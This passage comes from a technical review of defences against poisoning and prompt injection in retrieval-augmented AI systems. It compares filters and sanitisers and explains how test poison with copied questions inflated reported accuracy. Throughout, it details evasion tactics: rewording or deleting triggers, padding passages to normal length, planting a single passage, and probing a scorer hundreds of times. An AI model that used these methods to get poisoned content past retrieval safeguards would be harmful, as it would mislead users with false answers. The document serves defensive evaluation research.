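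where n is the number of planted passages retrieved and r is the share of the genuine top results that the index finds. With one planted passage and k = 5, the share is 20% if the index finds everything. At the fastest setting they tried, r was 0.72 and the share rose to about 26%. At the setting they used for their experiments, r was 0.98 and the effect almost disappeared.

Fewer planted passages reach the filter when attackers change more than the question. Kumar and Sahaym also padded planted passages to the length of genuine ones, since some filters treat unusual length as a warning sign. They did this in medical, legal and financial collections, with ten candidates per question. When they both deleted the question and added padding, the share of planted passages that still reached the filter fell to 18% in the medical collection, 50% in the legal one and 69% in the financial one.

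An attacker can avoid most of this loss by starting from a genuine passage and changing only the fact in question. After a further adjustment for length, survival for such passages was 0.96 in the medical collection, 0.86 on NQ and 0.76 in the legal collection. A genuine passage on the right subject already ranks well, and changing one fact barely alters its embedding.

None of these tests measured how often passages with a reworded question reach the top five in a full-size collection, which is the case that matters most to many operators. Rewording the question should reduce retrieval of planted passages less than deleting it does, because the passage still contains a sentence with the same meaning. If so, between 2.40 and 4.79 of the top five passages would be planted ones on NQ with Contriever.

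### Rewording a planted instruction

Filters against planted instructions have worked better in tests so far, although the attackers in those tests were not always trying to beat the filter. Guo and Wei tested artificial pages and then 2,350 real pages from blogs, product documentation and forums. On the real pages, they planted their original fixed instructions in one run and an adaptive set, meant to be harder to resist, in another. The table shows how often the model followed the planted instructions.

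| Defence | Fixed instructions | Adaptive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 28.9% |
| Character clean-up | 19.1% | 22.2% |
| Markup clean-up | 12.0% | 15.8% |
| All defences | 4.3% | 5.4% |

The adaptive instructions worked better in every system, including the one with no defence, but the defences were almost as effective in relative terms. Together they prevented 81% of otherwise successful attacks in both runs, and markup clean-up prevented 47% in one and 45% in the other. This suggests that the new instructions were better at getting the model to follow them but no better at getting past the filters. The rise from 4.3% to 5.4% is also close to the measurement error, since human labelling of a sample shifted the average rates by up to 0.8 points.

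Markup clean-up has an advantage over the overlap filter because it deletes hidden text regardless of wording. To avoid this, the attacker has to put the instruction in visible text, where a human reader might notice it. Guo and Wei leave for future work the case where the attacker knows the system's full prompt.

A learned sanitiser also removes instructions from visible text. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to copy a document while leaving out any instruction that does not belong there. The model also receives the user's request so that it can keep legitimate instructions, such as the items on a to-do list. Wang and colleagues built the training data from about 19,000 ordinary examples, using each one once unaltered and three times with a simulated attack inserted, usually at a random position.

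They then tested the sanitiser, DataFilter, on attacks with different wording and on some types that were not in its training data. One type used knowledge of the user's task to make the planted instruction look relevant. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, the two strongest attacks succeeded in about 42% of cases against an undefended GPT-4o. DataFilter reduced their success rates to 0.2% and 0.0%. Averaged over three benchmarks, the attack success rate fell from over 40% to about 2%, while performance on ordinary tasks dropped by about one point.

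These results show that the sanitiser handles unfamiliar wording, where the overlap filter fails. They are weaker evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who studies it and searches for text it misses. Wang and colleagues excluded optimisation-based attacks, arguing that these are harder to mount against closed models, but they acknowledge that the most advanced ones can break every existing defence.

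Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, designed their sanitiser with such attackers in mind. Language models have an attention mechanism, which gives each earlier piece of text a weight when the model produces the next one. PISanitizer uses these weights in four steps:

1. It gives the document to a language model and tells the model to obey any instructions in it.
2. It lets the model produce a single token and records how much attention that token pays to each token in the document. It averages these weights within each layer of the model and keeps the highest layer average.
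3. It smooths the resulting scores along the text, joins neighbouring peaks into one stretch, and deletes the stretch with the highest peak if that peak exceeds a threshold.
4. It repeats the process until it finds nothing more to delete, up to five times.

An instruction that strongly compels a model to obey also draws a lot of attention, which makes it easier to find. In the optimisation-based test, the attacker spent up to 500 rounds adjusting a string of text so that the answering model would follow the planted instruction. Across six datasets, this succeeded in 82% to 100% of cases without a defence and in no more than 2% with PISanitizer.

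That attacker optimised against the answering model and did not try to hide from the sanitiser. Geng and colleagues report that PISanitizer also withstands strong attacks adapted to it. Their argument is most convincing when the same model sanitises and answers, as it did by default. If the models differ, an attacker might find an instruction that the answering model follows but the sanitiser's model ignores. But in a separate test with simpler attacks, an 8-billion-parameter sanitiser kept the attack success rate at 2% or lower for larger answering models, including GPT-5.

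Neither sanitiser addresses the standard poisoning attack, whose payload contains no instruction. At most, they might remove a copied question, which the attacker can reword or omit.

### Watching the model's attention

Attention can also help find false facts. In *Through the Stealth Lens* (2026), Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues proposed the attention-variance filter, which measures how much attention the answering model gives each retrieved passage. A few planted passages can outweigh many genuine ones only if they influence the answer unusually strongly. The filter treats an outsized share of attention as a sign of this influence and removes the passages that receive it.

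Rewording the trigger is not enough to evade such a filter, because the score does not depend on whether the passage repeats the question. The attacker has to find wording that still produces the false answer but receives no more of the model's attention than a genuine passage. These aims conflict, so the attacker needs an optimisation procedure and access to the attention weights of the answering model or a similar one, whereas the attacker who beat Ring 1 only had to leave out a sentence.

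The filter's tests did not depend on copied questions, either. Kumar and Sahaym found the target question in only 0.2% of the poisoned passages they examined from its evaluation, although the attack repeated a fragment of text twice, which could also reveal the poisoning. The filter's published false-positive rates range from 5% to 45%. At 45%, a system that retrieved five genuine passages would lose about two of them.

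## How much of the filters' reported accuracy came from the test poison?

An attacker can get past a structural filter by rewording or deleting the question copied into a planted passage, yet many published tests use passages that still contain it. A high score in such a test may show only that the filter can find a copied question. In October 2026, Kumar and Sahaym measured how much this matters by checking which passages other researchers had used, then running ten defences on the same passages while removing one telltale feature, or cue, at a time.

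### Two measures of a test set

Both measures describe the poisoned passages themselves, so a researcher can calculate them before running any filter.

Containment is the share of poisoned passages that include their target question word for word. The calculation ignores capital letters, punctuation and extra spaces, but the words must appear in an unbroken string. Changing one word of the question in every passage would lower containment from 1 to 0.

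Length overlap is the share of poisoned passages whose length is normal for the collection. Normal means between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the genuine documents' word counts:

length overlap = |{x ∈ P : ℓ₅ ≤ words(x) ≤ ℓ₉₅}| / |P|

P is the set of poisoned passages, and ℓ₅ and ℓ₉₅ are the two percentiles. If the overlap is 0, a filter could find many of the poisoned passages just by counting words.

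Kumar and Sahaym applied the measures to PoisonedRAG passages in four collections. They used the original passages for NQ and generated those for the other three from templates.

| Collection | Documents | Containment | Length overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (NQ) | 24,295 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medical | 21,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Financial | 24,991 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Legal | 33,530 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

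Length overlap is a coarse measure. In the legal collection, every genuine document is exactly 150 words long, so a passage of any other length counts as abnormal. On NQ, the overlap is perfect because genuine passages range from about 8 to 195 words. But poisoned passages have around 37 words and the typical genuine passage has 81, so ranking passages from shortest to longest still gives an AUROC of 0.806.

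To test how well a single cue could identify poison, Kumar and Sahaym built one detector that checks only for the question and another that checks only length. Both caught all the poison in the medical passages. The question detector also caught all of it on NQ, where none of the ten defences ranked the passages better. A near-perfect score on such a test set is therefore not evidence that a filter uses anything beyond that cue.

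### What 21 evaluations tested against

Kumar and Sahaym then looked at the poison in 21 published evaluations of defences, using the papers, the released code and, where possible, the passages themselves.

| Poison used in the evaluation | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Contains the target question | 8 |
| Has a length or repetition cue instead | 5 |
| Has neither | 2 |
| Impossible to determine from what the researchers published | 6 |

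The eight include the evaluations of TRIS and TriShieldRAG. Of the five evaluations with a different cue, four used passages that repeat a piece of text between two and ten times. The fifth, for a detector called D-SCAN, compared poisoned passages of 119 to 162 words with genuine ones cut to 100. Counting words separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.999.

Part of the confusion comes from how PoisonedRAG released its data. The files contain only the payloads, and the code adds the question when it inserts a passage. Running the code therefore produces passages with a containment of 1, while loading the files directly produces passages with a containment of 0. A team that did either could truthfully report that it used the released poison.

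Twelve of the 21 evaluations give no false-positive rate at the threshold the filter uses, so a reader can't tell whether a low miss rate came from discarding many genuine documents. Only one reports a ranking measure such as AUROC. Three describe tests without the question, but they give only attack success rates. Two are the TRIS and TriShieldRAG tests described earlier. The third is TrustRAG, which describes removing the question by default, although its released code keeps it.

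### RAGuard with and without the question

RAGuard shows how much the choice of test can change a result. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, designed it to retrieve three times as many passages as the answering model will receive, usually 15 instead of five. It splits each passage R into two halves and calculates three scores:

- The perplexity difference, f(first half) − f(second half), is far from zero if one half is much less fluent than the other.
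- The perplexity maximum, max(f(first half), f(second half)), is high if either half is garbled.
- The text similarity, Sim(E(Q), E(R)), is high if the passage's embedding is unusually close to the question's.

The function f is the logarithm of the perplexity defined earlier. RAGuard compares each passage's scores with those of 1,000 texts drawn at random from the collection. It discards the passage if the perplexity difference is in the lowest or highest 2.5%, or if either of the other two scores is in the highest 2.5%. These limits should flag at most 10% of genuine passages. RAGuard then passes the best five remaining passages to the model.

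Cheng and colleagues report that RAGuard missed 3.8% of PoisonedRAG passages on NQ, 7.6% on MS MARCO and 5.9% on HotpotQA. They then tried to evade it by having GPT-4 paraphrase the poisoned passages and, separately, by having people rewrite them by hand to resemble genuine text. On NQ, RAGuard missed 4.8% of the GPT-4 passages and 1.7% of the handwritten ones, so rewriting the passages by hand made them easier to catch.

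Cheng and colleagues do not say whether the target question stayed at the front of the rewritten passages. If it did, the attacks left the main cue in place. The researchers also focused on white-box attacks, whose tuned triggers are often garbled. A more fluent payload after a garbled trigger would make the two halves of a passage differ more in fluency, which might explain why the handwritten passages were easier to catch.

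Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question from the original NQ passages. RAGuard's AUROC then fell from 0.953 to 0.758 and its miss rate rose from 19.1% to 76.3%, while its false-positive rate stayed at about 6%.

The two tests differ in much more than the treatment of the question:

| | Cheng and colleagues | Kumar and Sahaym |
|---|---|---|
| Version of RAGuard | Original | Re-implementation |
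| Main attack | White-box | Black-box |
| Change to the passages | Rewritten by GPT-4 or by people | Question deleted |
| Retriever | Contriever | MiniLM |
| Passages checked per question | 15 | 10 |
| Basis for the thresholds | 1,000 random texts | Up to 200 genuine retrieved passages |
| Miss rate on NQ before the change | 3.8% | 19.1% |
| Miss rate on NQ after the change | 4.8% (GPT-4), 1.7% (people) | 76.3% |

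Comparing the last row across the two columns would be misleading, since the re-implementation missed five times as many passages as the original even before the deletion. The rise in the re-implementation's miss rate from 19.1% to 76.3% is better evidence, because the filter, retriever and questions stayed the same. It shows that a filter built on RAGuard's three tests can depend heavily on the copied question, but it does not give the original system's miss rate.

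Kumar and Sahaym had to rebuild RAGuard because its developers released no code. The published description doesn't make clear how the threshold for the similarity test was set. Read literally, it would have the test discard almost every retrieved passage, because the 15 passages that a retriever picks from 2.7 million are nearly certain to be closer to the question than 97.5% of random texts are. Cheng and colleagues report a false-positive rate of only 2.8% on NQ, so they must have set the threshold in some other way.

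Some of their other figures also conflict. On MS MARCO, the perplexity tests alone missed 35.0% of the poisoned passages and the similarity test alone missed 79.8%. These rates add up to 114.8%, so at least 14.8% of the poisoned passages must have passed both kinds of test. Yet the reported miss rate for all three tests together is 7.6%. These numbers cannot all be right unless the thresholds changed between runs.

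### Removing one cue at a time

Deleting the question affected some of the other filters much more than others. The table gives miss rates on the same NQ passages. The learned scorer is a small neural network that Kumar and Sahaym trained to estimate the probability that a document is poisoned, using its length, overlap with the question, embedding and other features.

| Filter | With the question | Question deleted |
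|---|---|---|
| Question detector | 0% | 88.2% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7.0% |
| Learned scorer | 1.5% | 11.8% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% |
| Duplicate filter | 67.8% | 98.9% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 100% |

The duplicate filter also removes near-copies, and it probably caught some of the five passages because the shared question made them similar. The learned scorer remained accurate because the passages were still short. When Kumar and Sahaym instead altered a single fact in genuine passages and matched their length to the rest of the collection, the scorer's AUROC fell to 0.518, almost chance level, and it missed 94.8% of the altered passages.

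The most important cue differed between the two collections. In the financial collection, removing the question raised the learned scorer's miss rate by 42 points, while adjusting the length raised it by one. In the medical collection, removing the question raised it by one point and adjusting the length raised it by 98. A researcher who tested only one of these changes could conclude that the scorer was robust or that it was useless, depending on the collection.

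If the attacker lengthens a short passage by padding it with ordinary prose, the passage also becomes more fluent overall. A filter might then fail because of the added content rather than the length. Kumar and Sahaym therefore also padded the medical passages with the same prose after shuffling its words, which kept the length and vocabulary but removed the meaning.

| Filter | No padding | Ordinary prose | Shuffled words |
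|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 6.2% | 36.1% | 0% |
| RAGuard | 0% | 51.9% | 0% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 78.1% | 82.7% |
| Learned scorer | 0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |

The perplexity filter and RAGuard missed more poison when it was padded with prose, but missed none when it was padded with shuffled words. Perplexity is averaged over a text, so fluent padding lowers it and jumbled padding raises it. An earlier draft of the paper used the perplexity filter's failure as its main example of a length effect, but Kumar and Sahaym withdrew that claim after this test. TrustRAG and the learned scorer failed with both kinds of padding, so the meaning of the added text did not cause their failures. With shuffled words, 94% of the planted medical passages were retrieved and got past the learned scorer, up from none.

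The perplexity filter's 6.2% in the first column comes from another peculiarity of the test set. On NQ, the filter missed every original PoisonedRAG passage, all of which GPT-4 had written. It caught most of the medical passages because Kumar and Sahaym generated them from templates that produce clumsier text.

### Why a good ranking can give bad decisions

Despite missing 98.6% of the passages padded with shuffled words, the learned scorer still had an AUROC of 0.953, as noted earlier. (RAGuard's AUROC on the unaltered NQ passages is also 0.953, but this is a coincidence.)

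A filter can rank documents well and still let nearly all the poison through. Suppose it discards any passage whose estimated probability of being poisoned is above 0.5, and it scores every poisoned passage at about 0.99 and every genuine one at about 0.01. The attacker then pads the poisoned passages, and their scores fall to 0.2. They still rank above every genuine passage, so AUROC is still 1, but the filter lets them all through because they score below 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would catch them again.

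The learned scorer failed in a similar way. It had learned from its training data that short documents are usually poisoned, so it treated the extra length as a sign of a genuine document. At a threshold that removes 5% of genuine documents, it would have missed 32.1% of the padded passages instead of 98.6%. Kumar and Sahaym call this calibration collapse, because the ranking is still useful but the threshold is in the wrong place.

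Repairing the threshold is harder in practice, since the operator doesn't know which passages are poisoned. One option is to use genuine documents to set the score above which a passage counts as unusual. This still missed 75.0% of poisoned medical passages padded with ordinary prose, down from 98.3%, and removed another 1.5% of genuine documents.

In other cases the ranking no longer separates poisoned passages from genuine ones, which Kumar and Sahaym call signal collapse. When they removed both the question and the length cue from the medical passages, the learned scorer's AUROC fell to 0.503, close to chance, and resetting the threshold reduced the miss rate by only three points. RAGuard's failure on NQ is mostly signal collapse. Even at a threshold that removes 5% of genuine documents, it would miss 79.6% of the poisoned passages without the question.

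Calibration collapse also depends on the model that produces the score. When Kumar and Sahaym retrained the scorer without document length as a feature, its miss rate on passages padded with shuffled words fell to 2.6%. A gradient-boosted tree with all the original features missed none. But both models could still rely on the copied question. Without document length or the copied question as a cue, both missed every passage.

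An obvious cue can also make it impossible to test whether a threshold is well chosen. If a missed document does ρ times as much harm as a wrongly blocked one, the threshold that minimises expected harm is

τ = 1 / (1 + ρ)

With ρ = 20, the filter should discard any document with a probability of poisoning above 1/21, or about 0.05. The cues had pushed the scores for all 2,000 unaltered medical passages towards 0 or 1, and none fell between 0.05 and 0.5, so this threshold and the standard one of 0.5 gave identical decisions. The standard threshold, the one based on ρ and a version adjusted for trust in the source agreed on every document in 12 of the 26 combinations of collection and attack.

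### Filters that look for redundancy

TrustRAG and RAGDefender lost relatively little accuracy when the planted passages no longer contained the question, because they search for groups of similar passages rather than for the question. The five planted passages still resemble one another without it.

Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, designed RAGDefender to work without calling a language model. For questions that a single passage can answer, it has two stages:

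1. It sorts the retrieved passages into two clusters and finds the five most important words in the set. If more than half of the passages contain most of these words, it assumes that the larger cluster is poisoned. Otherwise it assumes that the smaller one is. The size of that cluster, N, is its estimate of the number of poisoned passages.
2. It finds the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages. Each passage scores the sum of the squared similarities of the pairs it belongs to, and RAGDefender removes the N passages with the highest scores.

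In an example from their conference slides, Kim and colleagues use four passages about the capital of France. Three falsely name Marseille, Strasbourg and Toulouse as the capital, and the genuine one describes Paris. To keep the example short, they use only three key words ("capital", "France" and "city"). Each false passage contains at least two of them and the genuine one contains only one, so the first stage estimates that three passages are poisoned. The three most similar pairs (0.33, 0.31 and 0.28) all consist of false passages. Under the published formula, the false passages score between 0.17 and 0.21 and the genuine one scores 0, so RAGDefender keeps only the passage about Paris.

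Genuine passages that agree could set off the same rule. If four passages correctly called Paris the capital and one named Marseille, the key words would appear in most of the set, and RAGDefender could remove the four correct ones. The main tests were unlikely to reveal this because, on NQ and MS MARCO, only one genuine passage per question contained the answer and the others were loosely related. On MS MARCO, the average similarity was 0.976 among poisoned passages and 0.309 among genuine ones.

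Kim and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how RAGDefender worked. With twice as many planted passages as genuine ones on MS MARCO, the attack succeeded on 12% of questions when the attacker substituted synonyms, 8% when they paraphrased the passages, and 15% when they made the passages as dissimilar as possible. Without a defence, the last attack succeeded on 97% of questions. Kim and colleagues left stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

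Kumar and Sahaym could use the developers' released code for TrustRAG and RAGDefender as well as their own versions. They first gave each filter ten passages per question, five planted and five genuine. Deleting the question reduced the share of poison removed from 99.6% to 98.0% for TrustRAG and from 88.4% to 83.0% for RAGDefender.

The results were less reassuring when the filters received only the five highest-ranked of those ten passages, as they would in normal use. TrustRAG removed 99.0% of the retrieved poison with the question and 85.0% without it, while RAGDefender's share fell from 71.4% to 59.6%. With the question in place, planted passages usually filled all five places, and TrustRAG reached 99.0% largely by discarding the entire set, which it did for 84 of 100 questions. The answering model then had no documents to use.

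Dahal and Xiong found a related failure in two detectors that make the system decline to answer when the retrieved passages look suspicious. They set the detectors' thresholds using clean passages. As the number of planted passages rose, the detectors caught less, and with five planted they stopped none of the 96 answers that contained the attacker's claim. The detectors look for gaps between scores, so they probably failed because no genuine passages remained for comparison.

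Redundancy also comes from how researchers build their test poison, and an attacker can reduce it. Padding the medical passages probably defeated TrustRAG because it made the five passages less alike. An attacker who plants only one passage, as in CorruptRAG, leaves these filters no group of similar passages to detect. With a single planted passage on HotpotQA, the attack still succeeded against RAGDefender on 20% of questions.

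Kumar and Sahaym also tested one attacker who could submit documents and see whether the learned scorer accepted them. After up to 500 attempts per document, 97.7% of the retrieved poison got past the scorer. The same passages, not adjusted for any other filter, got past RAGuard 89.7% of the time, RAGDefender 36.8% and TrustRAG 6.9%. However, TrustRAG also discarded almost half of the genuine documents in this test.

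### Small collections and rebuilt filters

Kumar and Sahaym used small collections and one main retriever, did not re-rank its results, and tested each combination of collection and attack on 40 questions. In most cases, they set the filters' thresholds from at most 200 genuine documents, so a cutoff meant to exclude the most extreme 1% depended on one or two documents. The large changes, such as RAGuard's rise from 19% to 76%, are unlikely to be due to chance, but differences of a few points could be.

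Rebuilding other researchers' filters also introduces errors. In an earlier draft, Kumar and Sahaym reported that an embedding-based filter called DRS blocked most genuine documents. They later found that they had fitted their own version of DRS on too few documents. Correcting this lowered its false-positive rate in the medical collection from 94.5% to 3.5%. They also rebuilt RAGuard but did not have the original code to check their version against.

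One table conflicts with their main result. They describe the starting passages for the 500-attempt attack as not containing the question, but RAGuard missed only 16% of those passages and the retriever returned 99% of them. These figures are close to the earlier ones for passages with the question (19% and 99%) and far from those for passages without it (76% and 93%), so the description is probably wrong. If it is correct, RAGuard depends on the copied question much less than the main experiment suggests.

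The two measures also poorly predict how a particular filter will perform. Kumar and Sahaym checked 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence to see whether removing a cue changed the miss rate as the measures predicted. The predictions were wrong in 40 of them, which is little better than guessing. They claim only that the measures show which collections make filters look near-perfect, and they base that claim on four collections.

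## What changes when a model checks each document against what it already knows?

The filters described so far judge a document by its wording, length, resemblance to other documents or the attention it receives, without checking its claim. In the third layer of TRIS, a language model called the verifier compares the claim with the answer it would give without any documents. Rewording the trigger does not get an attacker past this check, because the payload still has to state the false answer. But the check can only catch falsehoods about things the verifier knows, and in the TRIS experiments its effect depended heavily on which other filters were running.

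### How the verifier reaches a verdict

In the design by Bin Munir and colleagues, the verifier can be the answering model itself or a separate one. Layer 3 has four steps:

1. The verifier answers the question without seeing any documents.
2. It reads each document separately and summarises what the document claims about the question.
3. It judges whether that claim is compatible with its own answer, contradicts it, or leaves the matter uncertain.
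4. TRIS drops the document only if the contradiction is strong and nothing suggests a legitimate update. It keeps every other document, including any that the verifier cannot judge because it lacks confidence, the call fails or the reply is malformed.

Reading the documents one at a time removes the advantage of repetition. When a model reads them all together, five planted passages that make the same claim can outweigh one genuine passage. In Layer 3, the verifier compares its own answer with each passage separately.

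Asked "Which country has the largest population?", a verifier whose training data ends in 2021 would answer "China". That was correct then, but India overtook China in 2023. If the verifier applies the rule exactly, it would judge five retrieved documents as follows.

| Document | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A 2023 news report that India has overtaken China | Contradictory, with signs of an update | Keep |
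| A 2015 encyclopaedia entry that names China | Compatible | Keep |
| A web page that names Brazil | Contradictory | Drop |
| An undated ranking with India in first place | Contradictory | Drop |
| An article about how censuses work | Uncertain | Keep |

The check removes the false page about Brazil. It also removes a correct ranking and keeps an outdated entry, because it tests whether a document agrees with the verifier, not whether it is true. The answering model can still find the right answer in the news report.

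### Reworded triggers with the check switched on

Bin Munir and colleagues tested Layer 3 against the reworded triggers that had defeated their overlap filter. In this 100-question experiment, they ran the system with and without Layer 3 and kept Layers 1 and 2 the same.

| Measure | Layer 3 off | Layer 3 on |
|---|---|---|
| NQ, attack success rate | 32% | 15% |
| NQ, clean accuracy with poison present | 43% | 61% |
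| HotpotQA, clean accuracy with poison present | 34% | 45% |
| HotpotQA, planted passages left out of five | 2.55 | 1.22 |

The attack success rate on HotpotQA also fell from 44%, and fewer planted passages remained on NQ than the 2.51 that had got through the first two layers.

Layer 3 lowered the attack success rate and increased correct answers, whereas a stricter filter often lowers the attack success rate at the expense of correct answers. Both measures can improve because a question that no longer gets the attacker's answer can get the correct one instead. Across 100 NQ questions, adding Layer 3 reduced the attacker's answers from 32 to 15 and raised correct answers from 43 to 61, while other answers went from 25 to 24, assuming that no response contained both the attacker's answer and the correct one. Once a planted passage is removed, the model answers from the genuine passages or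 from its training, and both usually give the right answer on questions the verifier can answer.

Layer 3 helps only when the earlier filters have missed some poisoned documents. When they haven't, it may still discard genuine documents.

Another experiment suggests why removing about half of the remaining poison can have such a large effect. Bin Munir and colleagues varied the number of planted passages per NQ question with no defence running, and measured these attack success rates:

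| Planted passages | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0% | 47% | 54% | 64% | 66% |

Going from one poisoned passage to two makes by far the largest difference. Grouping leaves about two and a half of them on average, so a check that removes one or two more would often leave one or none. Removing one or two from the original five would have much less effect.

The recovery is incomplete. Accuracy in this test was 61% on NQ and 45% on HotpotQA, compared with 76% and 74% for the undefended system without any poison in the main comparison. Bin Munir and colleagues do not report how many genuine documents Layer 3 dropped in this test, so its false-positive rate is unknown.

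### How strong the evidence is

With 100 questions per run, some of these differences could be due to chance. Bin Munir and colleagues use a two-proportion z-test for other comparisons in their paper, and it can be applied here too:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions, and p is the rate in both runs combined. For the attack success rate on NQ, the difference is 0.17 and the denominator is 0.060, so z is 2.8. If Layer 3 had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur in about one experiment in 200 (p-value ≈ 0.005). The p-value for the accuracy gain is about 0.01 on NQ. On HotpotQA it is about 0.11, so chance could explain that gain.

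The benefit on NQ is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in attack success is about 5 to 29 percentage points. The z-test treats the two runs as independent samples, although they used the same questions. A paired test, which looks only at the questions whose outcome changed, might give stronger evidence, but it requires per-question results.

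The earlier test, which pinned planted passages to the top of the retrieved set, had only 30 NQ questions. With reworded triggers, Layer 3 reduced the attack success rate from 57% to 40% (17 questions to 12). When the payloads were varied too, the rate fell from 50% to 33%. Neither drop is convincing on its own (p ≈ 0.2 for each), though the larger test also showed a drop. When the passages contained copied questions, the rate was 10% with or without Layer 3.

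The standard attack already contradicts the model's prior knowledge whenever the model knows the answer. Rewording the trigger changes only whether the overlap filter removes the poisoned passage before Layer 3 checks it. Bin Munir and colleagues overstate their result when they say that rewording forces the attacker to make a contradictory claim, which Layer 3 then catches, because the reworded attack still succeeded on 40% of questions.

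### What the check does in combination with other filters

Bin Munir and colleagues switched the layers on and off separately in an ablation on NQ, with less favourable results. The table compares attack success rates with and without Layer 3 for copied questions and for triggers optimised against the retriever.

| Other filters in use | Copied, Layer 3 off | Copied, Layer 3 on | Optimised, Layer 3 off | Optimised, Layer 3 on |
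|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 68% | about 74% | about 71% |
| Grouping (Layer 1) | 33% | 11% | 57% | 27.8% |
| Overlap (Layer 2) | 4% | 3% | about 71% | 68% |
| Both | 3% | 9% | 53% | 27.8% |

Layer 3 works best against optimised triggers when grouping is also running. With the grouping and overlap filters both in place, it lowered the rate from 53% to 27.8%. The second figure comes from 90 questions instead of 100 because one of the ten batches did not finish, but the drop is still far larger than chance would explain (p < 0.001). The rate was also 27.8% without the overlap filter, so that filter contributed nothing here.

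On its own, Layer 3 had almost no effect on either attack. This is odd because Layer 3 checks each document separately, so grouping passages should not change the result for any one of them. Part of the explanation is that attack success jumps between one planted passage and two, so the attack could survive the removal of two or three of the five passages. But its success rate would still have fallen from 67% to about 50%, and it did not fall.

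The running times suggest that some calls to the verifier may also have failed, and TRIS keeps a document when its call fails. A question took about 3 seconds with Layer 3 alone, 0.15 seconds with Layer 3 and the overlap filter, and 15 seconds with all three layers. A verifier that reads every document should take longest when no other filter has removed any. Cached replies could also explain these times. Bin Munir and colleagues do not say how many documents received a verdict in each configuration, so the check may work better than the first row of the table shows.

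Layer 3 also made the full system worse against copied questions. Adding it to both filters raised the attack success rate from 3% to 9% on NQ and from 12% to 31% on HotpotQA. The increase on NQ could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07), but the one on HotpotQA very probably is not (p ≈ 0.001).

Bin Munir and colleagues attribute the harm to over-filtering, since Layer 3 sometimes drops genuine passages worded differently from the verifier's answer. Suppose two planted passages and 30 genuine ones get past the first two layers, and only three of the genuine ones state the correct answer. If the verifier wrongly drops those three, the planted passages are the only ones left that answer the question. HotpotQA makes this more likely because its questions combine facts from several articles. A passage may supply only one of those facts, and a verifier that gets the combined answer wrong will flag accurate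 passages as contradictory.

TRIS may add to the problem when it falls back to the unfiltered set, because this brings back any poisoned documents that an earlier layer had caught. Bin Munir and colleagues do not report how often this happened in the ablation.

Whether Layer 3 is worth using therefore depends on which attack the operator expects. On NQ, it raises the attack success rate by six points when the attacker copies the question and lowers it by 17 points when the attacker rewords it. If these figures held in practice, Layer 3 would lower the average attack success rate when more than about 26% of attackers reworded their triggers, since 6/(6 + 17) = 0.26. Bin Munir and colleagues leave constant checking out of their default configuration and recommend it for operators who expect reworded triggers.

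### Questions outside the model's training

Operators often use RAG to supply facts a model did not learn in training. For those facts, the verifier has no answer of its own to compare with a document. Bin Munir and colleagues tested this with ten questions about events after the answering model's training cutoff. Layer 3 abstained on all ten and dropped none of the 50 genuine documents. Layers 1 and 2 removed all 30 planted passages.

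Abstaining is right here, because a verifier that guessed could have discarded accurate news. But ten questions is a very small sample. A verifier that wrongly reached a verdict on a quarter of such questions would still abstain on all ten about 6% of the time.

The success of the first two layers is also weak evidence that they can stop reworded triggers. About half of the reworded passages got past both layers in the earlier tests, so when the filters caught 30 out of 30, the triggers were almost certainly copied questions. If an attacker reworded the trigger and targeted a recent event, Layer 3 would abstain and grouping would be the only remaining protection.

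The ten questions also leave out facts that have changed since training, such as the most populous country. The verifier may have high confidence in its outdated answer to such a question and so reject a correct document. The exception for legitimate updates should prevent this when a document states what changed and when, but many accurate documents give only the current fact. Attackers can also exploit this exception by presenting a false claim as an update.

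### TrustRAG's self-assessment

TrustRAG, whose first stage appeared in the earlier comparisons, has an optional second stage that also uses the model's own knowledge. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, designed the first stage to remove groups of very similar passages. To avoid losing genuine documents, it spares a group that appears to contain only one malicious passage and leaves that passage for the second stage, which works as follows:

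1. The model writes a short document containing what it already knows about the question. Zhou and colleagues generate only one, because earlier methods that generated several risked adding invented facts.
2. The model reads this document together with the retrieved ones. It groups consistent information, identifies conflicts and malicious content, and condenses the material into fewer documents that state which sources they came from.
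3. The model weighs its own knowledge against the condensed evidence, decides which is more credible, and gives the final answer.

TrustRAG differs from Layer 3 in two ways that could matter. Its model reads the documents together, so several planted passages can still support one another, whereas the TRIS verifier reads each document separately. TrustRAG can also answer from the model's own knowledge even if every retrieved document is false. Layer 3 can only remove documents, although the answering model may then rely on its training.

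Zhou and colleagues tested the two stages on NQ with three models and two attacks, PoisonedRAG and what they call a prompt injection attack. The latter uses a few passages adjusted to resemble many questions at once. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Attack | No defence | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | PoisonedRAG | 88% | 3% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PoisonedRAG | 98% | 6% | 2% |
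| GPT-4o | PoisonedRAG | 80% | 6% | 1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Prompt injection | 50% | 43% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompt injection | 93% | 52% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | Prompt injection | 41% | 41% | 1% |

The first stage removed nearly all the poison in the PoisonedRAG attack, so self-assessment had little left to catch. In the other attack, self-assessment accounted for most of the poison removed, and for all of it with GPT-4o. As with Layer 3, checking documents against the model's knowledge is most useful when the other filters miss the poison.

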